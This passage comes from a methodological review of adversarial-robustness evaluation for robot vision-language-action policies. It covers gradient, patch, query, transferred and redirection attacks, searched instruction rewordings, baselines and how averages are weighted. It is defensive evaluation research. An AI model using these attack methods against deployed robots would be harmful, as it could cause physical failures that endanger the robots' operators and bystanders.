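An attack may also do more damage when conditions are already poor. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each combination. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If the changes act independently in this sense, the retained shares multiply:

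s₁₁/s₀₀ = (s₁₀/s₀₀) × (s₀₁/s₀₀).

If two changes affect a policy independently, and it retains 80% of its success under one and 70% under the other, it should retain 56% under both. The researchers calculated a covariance that is negative exactly when the policy retains less than this expected share. It was consistently negative, so the changes did more damage together than expected from their separate effects. None of these changes was an attack, but the result is a reason to test attacks under varied lighting and camera positions as well as in the standard scene.

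### Removing the input

An attack may barely reduce a policy's success only because the policy ignores the attacked input, which researchers can check by removing that input. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success barely changed on the Object suite and fell by a large amount only on the Long suite. They then changed the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object.

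This casts doubt on OpenVLA-OFT's apparent resistance to reworded instructions, which lowered its performance by only 15.6 points. The policy could often infer the task from the scene, so the exact wording made little difference.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that models tend to ignore instructions "completely". This fits OpenVLA-OFT better than the other policies. The original OpenVLA dropped 49.7 points when instructions were reworded, which couldn't have happened if it ignored the words. Trinh and colleagues tested a policy called RD-VLA on LIBERO-Plus, and it fell from 92.5% to 25.4% under reworded instructions.

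Removing images gives a similar check on visual attacks. When every camera image was black, success fell to nearly zero. When only the main camera was blacked out, three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. The wrist camera also seems to explain much of the resistance to changes in lighting. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11.3 points under altered light, but a version without the wrist camera lost 27.1.

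A policy may withstand a patch in the main camera's view by relying on the wrist camera. Xu and colleagues put a separate patch in each camera's image, which is a harder test. A study that attacks only one camera could black out that camera as a baseline, to show how well the robot does without it. The attack can still lower performance below this baseline, because false information can do more harm than missing information.

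### Earlier attacks

Comparing a new attack with earlier ones shows whether it is an improvement. The comparison is fair only if the attacks have similar budgets. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, DURA and TMA-NES each made 204,800 queries to the policy to produce a patch. DURA's patch made OpenVLA fail 86.0% of rollouts, against 42.3% for TMA-NES.

A baseline attack can be weak even when it has the same budget as the attack being tested. The researchers found no directly comparable black-box attack for OpenVLA, so they had to adapt TMA, and the result was barely more harmful than a normal-looking picture. Outperforming this baseline therefore adds little to the finding that DURA did far more damage than a harmless patch.

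The comparison can also fail because the target is too weak. Xu and colleagues tested two earlier attacks, UADA and UPA, on the original OpenVLA. Each caused an average failure rate of 97.4%, and their own attack, EDPA, reached 100%. With every attack so close to the maximum, a reader can't tell how much stronger one is than another. On the retrained OpenVLA, UADA caused 78.3% of rollouts to fail, EDPA 65.8% and UPA 61.4%. UADA came out ahead, but the model had been retrained with EDPA patches, so it was best prepared for EDPA.

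These attacks also had unequal access to the policy. All the patches were the same size, but UADA and UPA need all the network's parameters, while EDPA needs only those of the image and instruction encoders. An attack that does equal damage with less access is the more serious threat, so a table of failure rates should also list the access each attack needs.

### When the robot rarely succeeds anyway

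A policy with low clean success has little room to fall, so its drop looks small. This is called a floor effect.

Trinh and colleagues found a more unusual case in SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks for evaluating policies built for real robots. They attacked OpenVLA's camera images on four tasks, with 60 rollouts per task in each condition. One attack changed the pixels in a single step. The other took ten smaller steps and usually found a more harmful change within the same per-pixel limit.

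| Task | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | −5.0 | −20.0 |
| Move one object near another | +6.7 | −20.0 |
| Open a drawer | −35.0 | −45.0 |
| Average of these three | −11.1 | −28.3 |
| Pick up a can | +28.0 | +33.0 |
| Average of all four | −1.3 | −13.0 |

*Changes in success rate in percentage points, with averages calculated from the task results in Trinh and colleagues.*

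Success at picking up the can was 10% without an attack, and the attacks raised it to about 38% and 43%. The researchers suggest that the policy was failing in a systematic way and that the attacks disrupted this. This is plausible, because earlier published success rates for the task were between 30% and 60%. The policy was probably able to pick up the can, and something in this set-up was stopping it. A run with random noise of the same size would show whether any disturbance had the same effect.

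The researchers excluded the can task from their comparisons. This is reasonable, because an attack improving a policy that isn't working properly is little evidence of how it affects one that is. But the exclusion raises the ten-step attack's average drop from 13.0 points to 28.3, and with the task included, the one-step attack's average drop almost disappears.

The paper reports results for the excluded task, so readers can calculate the average with and without it. Setting a minimum clean success rate before running any attacks is safer. Researchers who choose tasks afterward might be tempted to keep one the robot already does badly if an attack lowers its success rate, and drop it if the attack raises it.

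### Counting only what the robot could do

Many researchers attack only the tasks or rollouts in which the robot succeeds without an attack. This separates the attack's effect from the robot's ordinary failures and avoids using computing time on rollouts that would fail anyway.

Excluding tasks on which the robot often fails without an attack removes hard tasks from the result, and the robot may be easiest to disrupt on those. Suppose a robot has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. An attack lowers its success rate from 100% to 90% on the easy tasks and from 40% to 10% on the hard ones. The average drop is 20 percentage points over all tasks, but only 10 if the researcher keeps just the tasks with at least 50% success without the attack.

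Filtering out the rollouts that a policy fails without an attack also makes policies hard to compare, because each policy is then tested on a different set. A strong policy's set contains nearly all the rollouts, including difficult ones that are missing from a weak policy's set. Researchers can correct for this by also reporting results on the rollouts that every policy completed without an attack.

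Some of the selected rollouts would fail on a repeat even without an attack. To avoid attributing these failures to the attack, researchers can run the clean condition twice, use one run to select the rollouts, and compare the attacked run with the other clean run.

### Whether the robot can do the attacker's task

For an attack that tries to make the robot do a different task, another baseline is how often the robot completes that task when asked directly. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* calls this the "target-feasible" success rate. It runs the attack only on episodes in which the robot can complete both its normal task and the attacker's.

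Let c be the clean success rate and f the target-feasible rate, both in per cent. The share of episodes that pass both tests is at least c + f − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of c and f. For OpenVLA, c is 76.5 and f is 69.4, so between 45.9% and 69.4% of episodes pass both tests. Multiplying these limits by the attack's success rate gives a rough range for its success over all episodes.

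| Policy | Clean success | Success when asked to do the attacker's task | Attack success, qualifying episodes | Attack success, all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 69.4 | 91.8 | 42 to 64 |
| VLA-0 | 94.7 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 72 to 76 |
| π0.5 | 94.2 | 91.7 | 97.5 | 84 to 89 |

*Percentages from *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. The last column is an estimate that counts episodes outside the filter as not redirected.*

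OpenVLA looks more vulnerable than VLA-0 among qualifying episodes, those in which the robot could carry out the attacker's task. Across all episodes, the attack redirects VLA-0 more often, because VLA-0 follows instructions better and so has more qualifying episodes. Someone choosing between the two would need both the rate among qualifying episodes and the overall rate.

The target-feasible rates are hard to reconcile with the results in LIBERO-Plus. In that paper's goal-changing test, OpenVLA-OFT almost never completed the new task when asked for a different object. In the redirection study, the same type of policy completed the attacker's task in 94.8% of episodes when asked directly. The choice of tasks may explain the difference, since a robot can more easily switch to a task it has practised in that scene than to a new one. If so, the target-feasible rate depends on which alternative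 tasks the researchers choose, and it could be much lower if the attacker's goal were less familiar to the robot.

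## How the strength of the attack changes the measured drop

A drop measured with one attack is a lower estimate of what the best attack within the same budget could do. Let s₀ be the clean success rate, s_A the success rate under some attack A, and s* the lowest rate that any permitted perturbation can produce. Attack A uses a permitted perturbation, so s* can't be higher than s_A, and

s₀ − s_A ≤ s₀ − s*.

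Unless it is due to sampling error (chance variation in a limited number of rollouts), a large drop proves that the policy is vulnerable, but a small drop can come from either a robust policy or a poor attack.

In *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked the VLA π0.5 on a LIBERO task, changing each pixel by at most 3 of 255 brightness levels. One optimised attack didn't lower the success rate at all, while two others with the same pixel limit lowered it by 98 points. A study that used only the first attack could have reported that the policy was perfectly robust. The researchers attributed the first attack's failure to a penalty that kept its changes too small.

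The measured drop also depends on how much computation the attack uses. The two successful attacks improved their perturbation over 40 rounds. In earlier trials with three rounds, the drop was only about 7 points, even though the pixel limits were higher.

### Three policies under noise and two gradient attacks

Trinh and colleagues compared three policies on LIBERO in July 2026. OpenVLA-OFT produces an action directly from the image and instruction, DeepThinkVLA first writes a short plan in words, and RD-VLA repeats an internal calculation twelve times before it acts. They ran every condition on four suites with three random seeds, which gives 12 cells of 50 rollouts each, or 600 rollouts per policy and condition.

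| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.5 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 89.0 | 92.7 | 14.8 |
| One-step gradient attack | 83.5 | 55.8 | 65.2 (transferred) |
| Ten-step gradient attack | 18.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |

*Success rates in per cent, from Trinh and colleagues. Both gradient attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255.*

OpenVLA-OFT looks much more robust than DeepThinkVLA under the one-step attack, but less robust under the ten-step attack, which has the same pixel limit. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal, since the two policies' 95% confidence intervals, the ranges in which their true success rates plausibly lie, don't overlap under either attack.

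The noise test reveals even less of OpenVLA-OFT's weakness. The model lost 7.5 points under noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is about 51 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. It lost 78.3 points under a ten-step attack that changed no pixel by more than 8 levels.

RD-VLA's 65.2% isn't comparable with the other one-step figures because the attack applied perturbations computed on DeepThinkVLA and never used RD-VLA's own gradients.

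OpenVLA-OFT's average under the one-step attack also includes an odd result. On the Long suite, its success rate averaged 56.7%, with a standard deviation of 49 points over the three seeds. Two seeds near 85% and one near zero would produce these numbers. Without the Long suite, the model's average is 92.4%, so this result makes the one-step attack look stronger than it probably was.

The ranking under the ten-step attack may not be final either. The researchers computed the one-step attack on DeepThinkVLA with its written plan held fixed, then let the policy write a new plan from the altered image. An attack that also tried to corrupt the plan might do more damage. DeepThinkVLA's success rate under the best attack is therefore at most 49.8%, and it could be lower than OpenVLA-OFT's.

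### Why some attacks find more damage

A one-step attack, like the one Huang and colleagues used on Atari games, changes every pixel at once using a single calculation. That calculation is accurate only near the original image, so a change that it predicts will be harmful may have little effect if the step is large. A ten-step attack makes a smaller change, recalculates and repeats, while staying within the same limit on how much each pixel can change.

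How much extra attack steps lower the success rate depends on the policy. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 83.8% with one step and 35.2% with ten. DeepThinkVLA's was 75.0% with one step and 75.5% with ten, so the extra steps did not lower it further. No standard correction converts a one-step drop into a ten-step drop.

A query-based attack tries altered inputs and keeps the changes that work. One such attack with 100 queries left OpenVLA-OFT with a 95.5% success rate, only one percentage point below its rate on clean inputs. We can't infer much about black-box attackers in general from this result, because the number of queries is part of an attack's budget. The DURA attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* used about two thousand times as many queries.

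Trinh and colleagues ran the 100-query attack partly to check for gradient masking, in which a policy's misleading gradients make gradient attacks look weaker than they should. The 100-query attack doesn't use gradients, so if it had done more damage than the gradient attacks, that would have suggested masking. Its failure is only weak evidence against masking because it used so few queries. The ten-step attack is better evidence that the gradients were useful, since it relied on them and caused most rollouts to fail.

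A transferred attack is one developed on a different policy from the one it is used against. *How vulnerable is my policy?* (Patil, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer among five policies trained by imitation, using one fixed pattern made for each policy and added to every camera image. The table shows two of the policies on two tasks, lifting a cube (Lift) and pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T). Diffusion Policy generates movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and LSTM-GMM is a network with a memory of earlier observations.

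| Policy and task | Random noise | Patterns made on the other four policies | Pattern made on the policy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, Lift | 100 | 100 in every case | 0 |
| Diffusion Policy, Push-T | 82 | 61 to 80 | 14 |
| LSTM-GMM, Lift | 84 | 0 to 50 | 0 |
| LSTM-GMM, Push-T | 61 | 8 to 14 | 9 |

*Success rates in per cent, from Patil and colleagues.*

On the cube task, Diffusion Policy failed every rollout under the adversarial pattern made for it but resisted every pattern transferred from another policy. A researcher who had only the transferred patterns would have measured no drop. LSTM-GMM did not resist transferred patterns in this way, and on Push-T they reduced its performance about as much as the pattern made for it.

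Small differences between policies can stop an attack from transferring. A pattern made for a Diffusion Policy with a ResNet-18 image-processing network reduced that policy's success at lifting the cube from 100% to zero, but had no effect on one with ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family. On Push-T, however, the transferred attack reduced the ResNet-50 policy's success from 78% to 54%. Resistance to transferred attacks on one task is therefore poor evidence of resistance on another, and even weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who obtains the policy itself.

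### Adapting the attack to the system

Research on image classifiers had the same problem several years earlier. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, other researchers soon showed that most papers proposing defences were wrong, largely because security evaluations are hard to do well. A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker waits until the defence is complete, studies it, and builds an attack limited only by the threat model. If the defenders change the system, they need to test it with a new adaptive attack. The paper likens this final test to evaluating a model on test data.

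*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines thirteen defences by reading each paper for likely weak points and designing attacks around them. It also cautions that a poorly evaluated technique may still have value, though nobody has yet shown convincingly that it works.

An adaptive attack still has to follow the rules stated in the defence's claim. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of a defence that claims robustness to white-box attacks with a total change below 1.5, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. An attack with a change of 3 would not refute that claim.

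Recent robot studies also adapt their attacks to the policies they test. Patil and colleagues found that standard attacks largely failed on policies that choose an action through repeated sampling or noise removal, so they designed new attacks for these policies. Testing with only the standard attacks would have made the policies look safer than they were.

Pan and colleagues tested the value of adaptation more directly. The π0.5 policy starts with random numbers and refines them into a movement over five steps. The Visual-PGD attack targets only the final movement, while their adapted attack, TPCA, also targets the refinement steps. Both attacks had 40 rounds of optimisation and otherwise identical settings, so any difference in the drop comes from the adaptation rather than extra computing. With changes limited to one brightness level, TPCA lowered success by 38 points and Visual-PGD by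 17.

A stronger kind of attack can also do less damage than a weaker one, which is a sign that its search has failed. Patil and colleagues tested an attack that calculates a new perturbation for every image. This attack could use the same fixed pattern every time, so with an equal pixel limit its best version must do at least as much damage as any fixed pattern. But on the cube task, Diffusion Policy succeeded 25% of the time under this attack and 0% under the fixed pattern. If the pixel limits were equal, the per-image attack did much less damage than it could have. One possible reason is that its perturbations are calculated to make each action wrong, and errors in changing directions may partly cancel, while a fixed pattern may push the arm the same way throughout the rollout.

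No single attack is best on every input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests running several attacks, keeping the most harmful result for each image, and averaging those results. If two attacks each reduce success from 100% to 50% but cause different halves of the rollouts to fail, counting the worse result for each rollout gives a success rate of zero.

Robots sometimes fail by chance even without an attack, so counting a rollout as broken if any of several attacks makes it fail can overstate the drop. If a policy has an independent 90% chance of success on every run, five useless attacks will appear to break 41% of rollouts, since 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. The right baseline is five clean runs scored the same way.

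### A drop is one point on a curve

Every drop depends on a budget, so researchers learn more from testing several. Trinh and colleagues used five pixel limits for the one-step attack.

| Pixel limit | OpenVLA-OFT, one step | OpenVLA-OFT, ten steps | DeepThinkVLA, one step | DeepThinkVLA, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 96.2 | – | 86.2 | – |
| 4/255 | 83.8 | 35.2 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| 8/255 | 83.5 | 18.2 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
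| 16/255 | 84.5 | – | 41.5 | – |
| 32/255 | 78.8 | – | 25.8 | – |

*Success rates in per cent, from Trinh and colleagues.*

OpenVLA-OFT's one-step results barely change between 4/255 and 16/255, but the ten-step results show that the policy does not tolerate large changes. In a further test at 16/255, it failed every rollout under a version of the ten-step attack that allows for small shifts and brightness changes in the image. Any perturbation permitted at 16/255 is also permitted at 32/255, so the best attack at 32/255 must also reduce the success rate to zero or near zero. The one-step attack left it at 78.8%, missing almost all of the possible drop.

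As the attack budget rises, the robot's success rate under the best possible attack can only fall or stay the same. If the measured success rate rises by more than sampling error, the attack used at the larger budget wasn't the best one available.

Good attacks become impossible to tell apart when the pixel limit is large. Pan and colleagues found this when they tested π0.5 at three pixel limits, with two extra tasks at the two lower limits.

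| Pixel limit | Task 1, TPCA | Task 1, Visual-PGD | Task 2, TPCA | Task 2, Visual-PGD | Task 3, TPCA | Task 3, Visual-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 98 | 98 | – | – | – | – |
| 2/255 | 91 | 87 | 35 | 22 | 47 | 43 |
| 1/255 | 38 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

*Drops in success rate in percentage points, from Pan and colleagues. All three tasks come from LIBERO's Spatial suite.*

At 3/255, both attacks cause almost total failure on the first task, so their equal drops don't show that they are equally strong. At 1/255, TPCA's drop on that task is more than twice the other attack's. Much of the literature on adversarial attacks uses 8/255, which would probably hide this difference too. On the other two tasks, 1/255 is too small for either attack to have much effect. The budgets tested need to cover the range where success falls from nearly normal to nearly zero, and that range differs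 between tasks.

The samples are small, with eight or nine seeds per condition. The paper lists three trials per seed, but the drops for individual seeds at 1/255 are multiples of 20 percentage points, which suggests five. If so, TPCA reduced the policy's successes by 15 across 40 rollouts, and Visual-PGD reduced them by 7. The researchers also excluded seeds with less than 80% clean success before comparing the attacks, so the results apply only to starting conditions the policy normally handles well.

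When the success rate can't fall any further, the size of the change in the robot's actions may still distinguish two attacks. At 3/255, TPCA displaced the commanded movements by an average of 1.91 units and Visual-PGD by 1.41. But this measure can saturate too. RD-VLA failed every rollout under ten-step attacks at both 4/255 and 8/255, and its average action error was almost the same at both limits (1.51 and 1.54).

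One way to summarise a curve is to give the budget at which a policy loses half its clean success. Under the ten-step attack, OpenVLA-OFT lost half its clean success below 4/255, while DeepThinkVLA still had slightly more than half at 8/255. Under the one-step attack, OpenVLA-OFT still had more than half at 32/255. This budget depends on the attack as much as the drop does, so a paper that reports it should name the attack.

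### Fixed and searched instructions

Researchers can alter instructions with a fixed set of rewordings or search for the wording that causes the most failures. The fixed rewordings in LIBERO-Plus lowered success by an average of 25.3 points. In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) instead trained a program to find varied instructions that made simulated robots fail. The average success rate of π0 and OpenVLA fell from 93.33% to 5.85%, a drop of 87.5 points.

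The two studies differ in more than the search, so the 62-point gap doesn't measure the search's effect exactly. The instructions found by search may also require more than the originals. Promptfoo's *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility*, an entry in the company's database of AI vulnerabilities, reproduces some examples. One turns a short request to put a black bowl on a plate into a long sentence that also requires the robot to centre the bowl precisely and leave every other object undisturbed. A policy may struggle with the extra requirements as well as the unfamiliar wording. A fair baseline would be instructions of the same length with the same requirements, written without searching for failures.

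The measured drop also depends on how many edits the attack is allowed. SABER's search, which permits only small edits, lowered success by just 20.6 points. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* reports the median number of character edits among the instructions that succeeded as attacks. This median describes how much the successful attacks changed the text, but it isn't a limit set on the attacker. To show what an attacker could do with five edits or with twenty, a study would have to set each limit in advance and include the failed attempts in its results.

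The number of tries is another part of the budget, and it can make a search look more effective than it is. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts however the instruction is worded, and a researcher tries 50 harmless rewordings once each. About five will fail by chance. Reporting those five as successful attacks would suggest a drop of 90 points, when the true drop is zero. Rerunning the chosen instructions with new random seeds removes this error. The same applies to picking the worst of several fixed perturbations.

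In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for failures that realistic instructions could cause, rather than for the largest drop. Their method, Q-DIG, uses a language model to rewrite an instruction in eight styles, such as slang or needlessly formal wording, and keeps the best instruction it finds in each. In one example, a robot that could "push coke can" failed when asked to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

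Q-DIG scores each instruction by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate with that instruction. An instruction that works half the time gets the highest score, and one that always fails gets zero. Q-DIG uses this score to avoid extreme wordings that no user would write. In a user study, participants judged its instructions more natural than those from the comparison methods. But a drop measured with these instructions can't estimate the worst case, because the score steers the search away from instructions that always fail.

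Srikanth and colleagues used only the Goal suite from LIBERO, because policies could solve the tasks in other suites, such as Spatial, from the images alone. Even a very good search for harmful wordings would find few in those suites.

### Which attacker the figure describes

A common objection to the strongest attacks is that no real attacker could carry them out. The ten-step attack needs the policy's internal parameters and direct control of the camera image. Trinh and colleagues report that it also takes about ten times as long as running the policy normally. A simulator can pause during the calculation, but a real arm keeps moving. The researchers treat these attacks as a test of how sensitive a policy is to its images, and don't claim that the same perturbations would work in the physical world.

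A 78-point drop under a ten-step attack doesn't predict that 78 in every 100 tasks will fail in real use. The objection is right about that, but it is a weaker reason to skip such tests. Patil and colleagues point out that developers increasingly publish the parameters of their robot policies, which gives attackers white-box access. An attacker can also compute a fixed pattern in advance instead of while the robot is running, although the pattern must still reach the camera image.

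A worst-case result also applies only to the type of attack budget used in the test. A policy that withstands every change of up to 8 brightness levels to each pixel may still fail against a small patch placed in view, because the patch can change the few pixels it covers completely.

| Test | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Random noise or fixed rewordings | How well does the policy cope with changes that nobody chose to cause failure? |
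| Transferred attack | What could someone do with access to a similar policy, but not to this one? |
| Query-based attack | What could someone do by trying inputs and watching the output, with a stated number of tries? |
| One-step gradient attack | Is there a weakness that a quick, cheap search can find? |
| Multi-step attack adapted to the policy | How much damage can researchers find within this budget when they know everything about the policy? |
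| Search limited to natural wordings | Which instructions might a real user give that the robot can't handle reliably? |

If a warehouse robot's policy is secret and its camera connection is protected, its owner may care most about transferred patches and ordinary rewordings. A developer who claims that a policy is robust to any small change in its images needs to test it with the adapted multi-step attack, because a single harmful perturbation within the limit would disprove the claim.

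## Spread across tasks and perturbations, and measures of the worst cases

An attack that makes a robot fail one task every time but barely affects another can produce the same mean drop in performance as an attack that moderately affects both. To show the difference, researchers can report results separately for each task and each type of perturbation, or calculate measures of the worst results.

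### Seven policies under 22 perturbations

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs on the 40 tasks in LIBERO's four main suites. Each policy attempted every task under 22 perturbations, at three severities each, with five random seeds, for 13,200 perturbed rollouts per policy. With 200 clean rollouts per policy as a baseline, the total across all seven is 93,800.

The perturbations come from a fixed list that includes blurred images, misspelled instructions, false readings of the arm's position, delayed movements and extra objects on the table. The researchers didn't optimise them against any policy, so a deliberate attack could degrade performance more.

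| Policy | Clean success | Perturbed success | Drop, points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 34.3 | 64.6 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 36.0 | 62.3 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 35.7 | 62.1 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 37.6 | 60.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 43.9 | 52.6 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 50.2 |

*Percentages, averaged over all perturbations and severities, from Chen and colleagues.*

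UniVLA's success rate fell by fewer points than OpenVLA-OFT's (39.3 against 43.9), but UniVLA retained a smaller share of its clean success (50.2% against 52.6%) because its clean success rate was only 79%. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, measured a clean success rate of 93.9% for UniVLA on the same four suites. They allowed up to 520 steps for the Long suite, while Chen and colleagues stopped every rollout after 220, which may explain part of the gap. UniVLA's position in the table could change with a longer limit.

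The results at the mildest severity are also puzzling. π0.5 succeeded in 97% of clean rollouts, but in no more than 76% under any perturbation at its mildest setting. Even light JPEG compression, the mildest setting of its kind, lowered the success rate by 22.5 points, though it barely changes an image. π0.5 succeeded in 75.5% of rollouts with one extra object on the table and in 93% with five. That rise of 17.5 points, with 200 rollouts per setting, is too large to come from sampling variation, which Chen and colleagues suggest can explain small reversals of this kind.

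Something other than the perturbations may therefore be lowering success in the perturbed runs. One possible cause is the 220-step limit. If a slight delay made almost every Long task run out of time, success over the four suites would fall to about 75%, close to π0.5's results at the mildest settings. However, the clean runs had the same limit, and the 93% success with five extra objects doesn't fit this explanation either. Running the perturbation software at zero strength would show how much of the loss comes from the test set-up. Without that check, comparisons between perturbations are more reliable than the size of any single drop.

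### Similar averages, different failures

The next table shows retention for five of the 22 perturbations, averaged over the seven policies and the three severities.

| Perturbation | Mean retention | Least robust policy | Most robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes covering 10 to 40% of the image | 32.7 | 22.8 | 44.2 |
| False readings of the gripper's position and angle | 39.1 | 29.3 | 50.7 |
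| Motion blur | 45.9 | 2.3 | 68.6 |
| Movements delayed by one to five steps | 47.7 | 42.3 | 58.8 |
| Distractor instructions (one to three extra clauses) | 48.5 | 0.4 | 71.7 |

*Percentages, from Chen and colleagues.*

The mean share of clean success that policies retained was nearly the same under motion blur, delay and distractor instructions. Delay harmed every policy to a similar degree, so its mean of 47.7% describes its effect fairly. The mean for distractor instructions, 48.5%, describes none of the seven policies, because OpenVLA-OFT retained 0.4% and AVA-VLA 1.4%, while the other five retained between 65% and 72%. This perturbation keeps the original instruction and adds other clauses to it, and a single added clause made OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA fail almost every rollout.

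The same failure is hard to see in OpenVLA-OFT's average over all four language perturbations, which is 49%. It retained 64% to 67% under the other three, which reword the instruction, leave out details or add spelling mistakes. A developer who saw only the average might try to improve how the policy handles language in general, when the urgent problem is extra clauses.

An average over severities can also hide a collapse. As motion blur increased, OpenVLA-OFT's retention fell from 60.5% to 28.6% and then to 2.2%, and π0.5's fell from 67.0% to 35.6% and then to 0.5%. TBD-VLA stayed near 68% throughout, while UniVLA had already fallen to 5% at the mildest setting. OpenVLA-OFT's average of about 30% is close to its retention at medium blur but is a poor guide to its retention at mild or severe blur.

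### How the weights change an average

Every average gives a weight to each result, even if the researchers never chose the weights deliberately. Suppose a test has G groups of rollouts, such as tasks or types of perturbation, and group g has n_g rollouts, of which s_g succeed. A micro-average, or pooled average, divides all the successes by all the rollouts:

Σ s_g / Σ n_g.

A macro-average calculates a success rate for each group and then averages the rates:

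(1/G) Σ (s_g / n_g).

The micro-average gives larger groups more weight, while the macro-average weights all groups equally. They agree when every group has the same number of rollouts, as in *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated robot-hand benchmark with ten trials per task. They usually differ when group sizes differ. LIBERO-Plus, the study of ordinary scene changes by Fei and colleagues, has seven categories of different sizes. *CASD* (2026), which tests policies on LIBERO-Plus, notes that the pooled score isn't the mean of the seven category scores.

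*ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark with 48 tasks in six families, reports success rates averaged over families and over tasks. For a policy called DM0.5, the success rates of the families range from 13.1% to 59.9%. The average is 34.1% when each family counts equally and 36.2% when each task counts equally. The per-task average is higher because the policy's two best families are among the larger ones.

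In LIBERO-MOR, every perturbation has 600 rollouts per policy, so pooling the rollouts gives the 22 perturbations equal weight. Chen and colleagues also sort the perturbations into five domains by where they enter the system. Pooling does not weight these domains equally, because ten of the 22 perturbations affect vision.

| Domain | Perturbations | Weight in the published average | Mean retention |
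|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 10 | 45% | 55.4 |
| Language | 4 | 18% | 56.4 |
| Readings of the robot's own position | 3 | 14% | 54.0 |
| Action | 3 | 14% | 60.8 |
| Environment | 2 | 9% | 73.8 |

*Retention in per cent, averaged over seven policies, from Chen and colleagues. Weights calculated from the number of perturbations.*

Mean retention over the seven policies is 57.8% with equal weight per perturbation and 60.1% with equal weight per domain. The two means are close, but the choice of weighting changes the ranking. UniVLA is weakest in vision, where it retains only 39.5%. Equal weight per domain reduces vision's share of the average from almost half to a fifth, which raises UniVLA's retention from 50.2% to 56.0% and moves it from last place to fifth, above OpenVLA-OFT (54.3%) and AVA-VLA (53.0%).

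Neither set of weights is correct in general. A benchmark that divides blur into motion blur and defocus blur gives it twice the weight of one that treats it as a single perturbation. Severity levels also act as weights, since a domain will look fragile if its strong settings are very strong. To make severities more comparable, Sawada and Kasahara scale most of their perturbations by a fixed unit for each parameter, such as 3.48 degrees of camera rotation or 6.4 centimetres of camera distance. Even then, one unit of camera rotation may not be as common in practice as one unit of distance.

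For a particular robot, the best weight for each condition is how often the robot will meet it. Under motion blur, TBD-VLA retained 69% and π0.5 retained 34%, but when readings of the robot's own position went missing, TBD-VLA retained 38% and π0.5 retained 73%. The better purchase is therefore TBD-VLA for a robot whose camera often shakes and π0.5 for one with an unreliable joint sensor. Chen and colleagues accept this, and describe their overall score as a summary of one particular mixture of tests.

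If an attacker can produce any of the tested conditions, these frequencies don't apply, and the lowest success rate is the result that matters.

### Measures of spread and of the worst results

Suppose a robot has a 100% success rate on each of ten tasks without an attack. Attack A lowers its success rate by 14 percentage points on every task. Attack B lowers it by 5 points on nine tasks and by 95 points on the tenth. The mean drop is 14 points in both cases, since (9 × 5 + 95)/10 = 14.

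| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean drop | 14 | 14 |
| Standard deviation across tasks | 0 | 27 |
| 90% quantile of the drop | 14 | 5 |
| Share of tasks that lose more than 50 points | 0% | 10% |
| Mean drop on the worst fifth of tasks | 14 | 50 |
| Mean drop on the worst tenth of tasks | 14 | 95 |
| Worst-case drop | 14 | 95 |

*Points, except where marked.*

The standard deviation is the square root of the mean squared distance from the average. It shows that attack B's effects are uneven, but not whether the unusual tasks were harmed more or less than the rest. A robot that lost 23 points on nine tasks and nothing on the tenth would have a standard deviation of about 7 only because the attack didn't harm one task. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), which tests whether robots can finish a task after something has gone wrong, uses the standard deviation across tasks to measure how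 consistently a policy recovers. A policy that never recovers has a standard deviation of zero, so a low value means little without the average.

The 90% quantile here is the smallest drop that at most a tenth of the tasks exceed. For attack B this is 5 points, because only one task in ten loses more than that. The quantile does not depend on how much that task loses, so it would still be 5 points if the task lost 6 points instead of 95. By this measure, attack B even looks milder than attack A.

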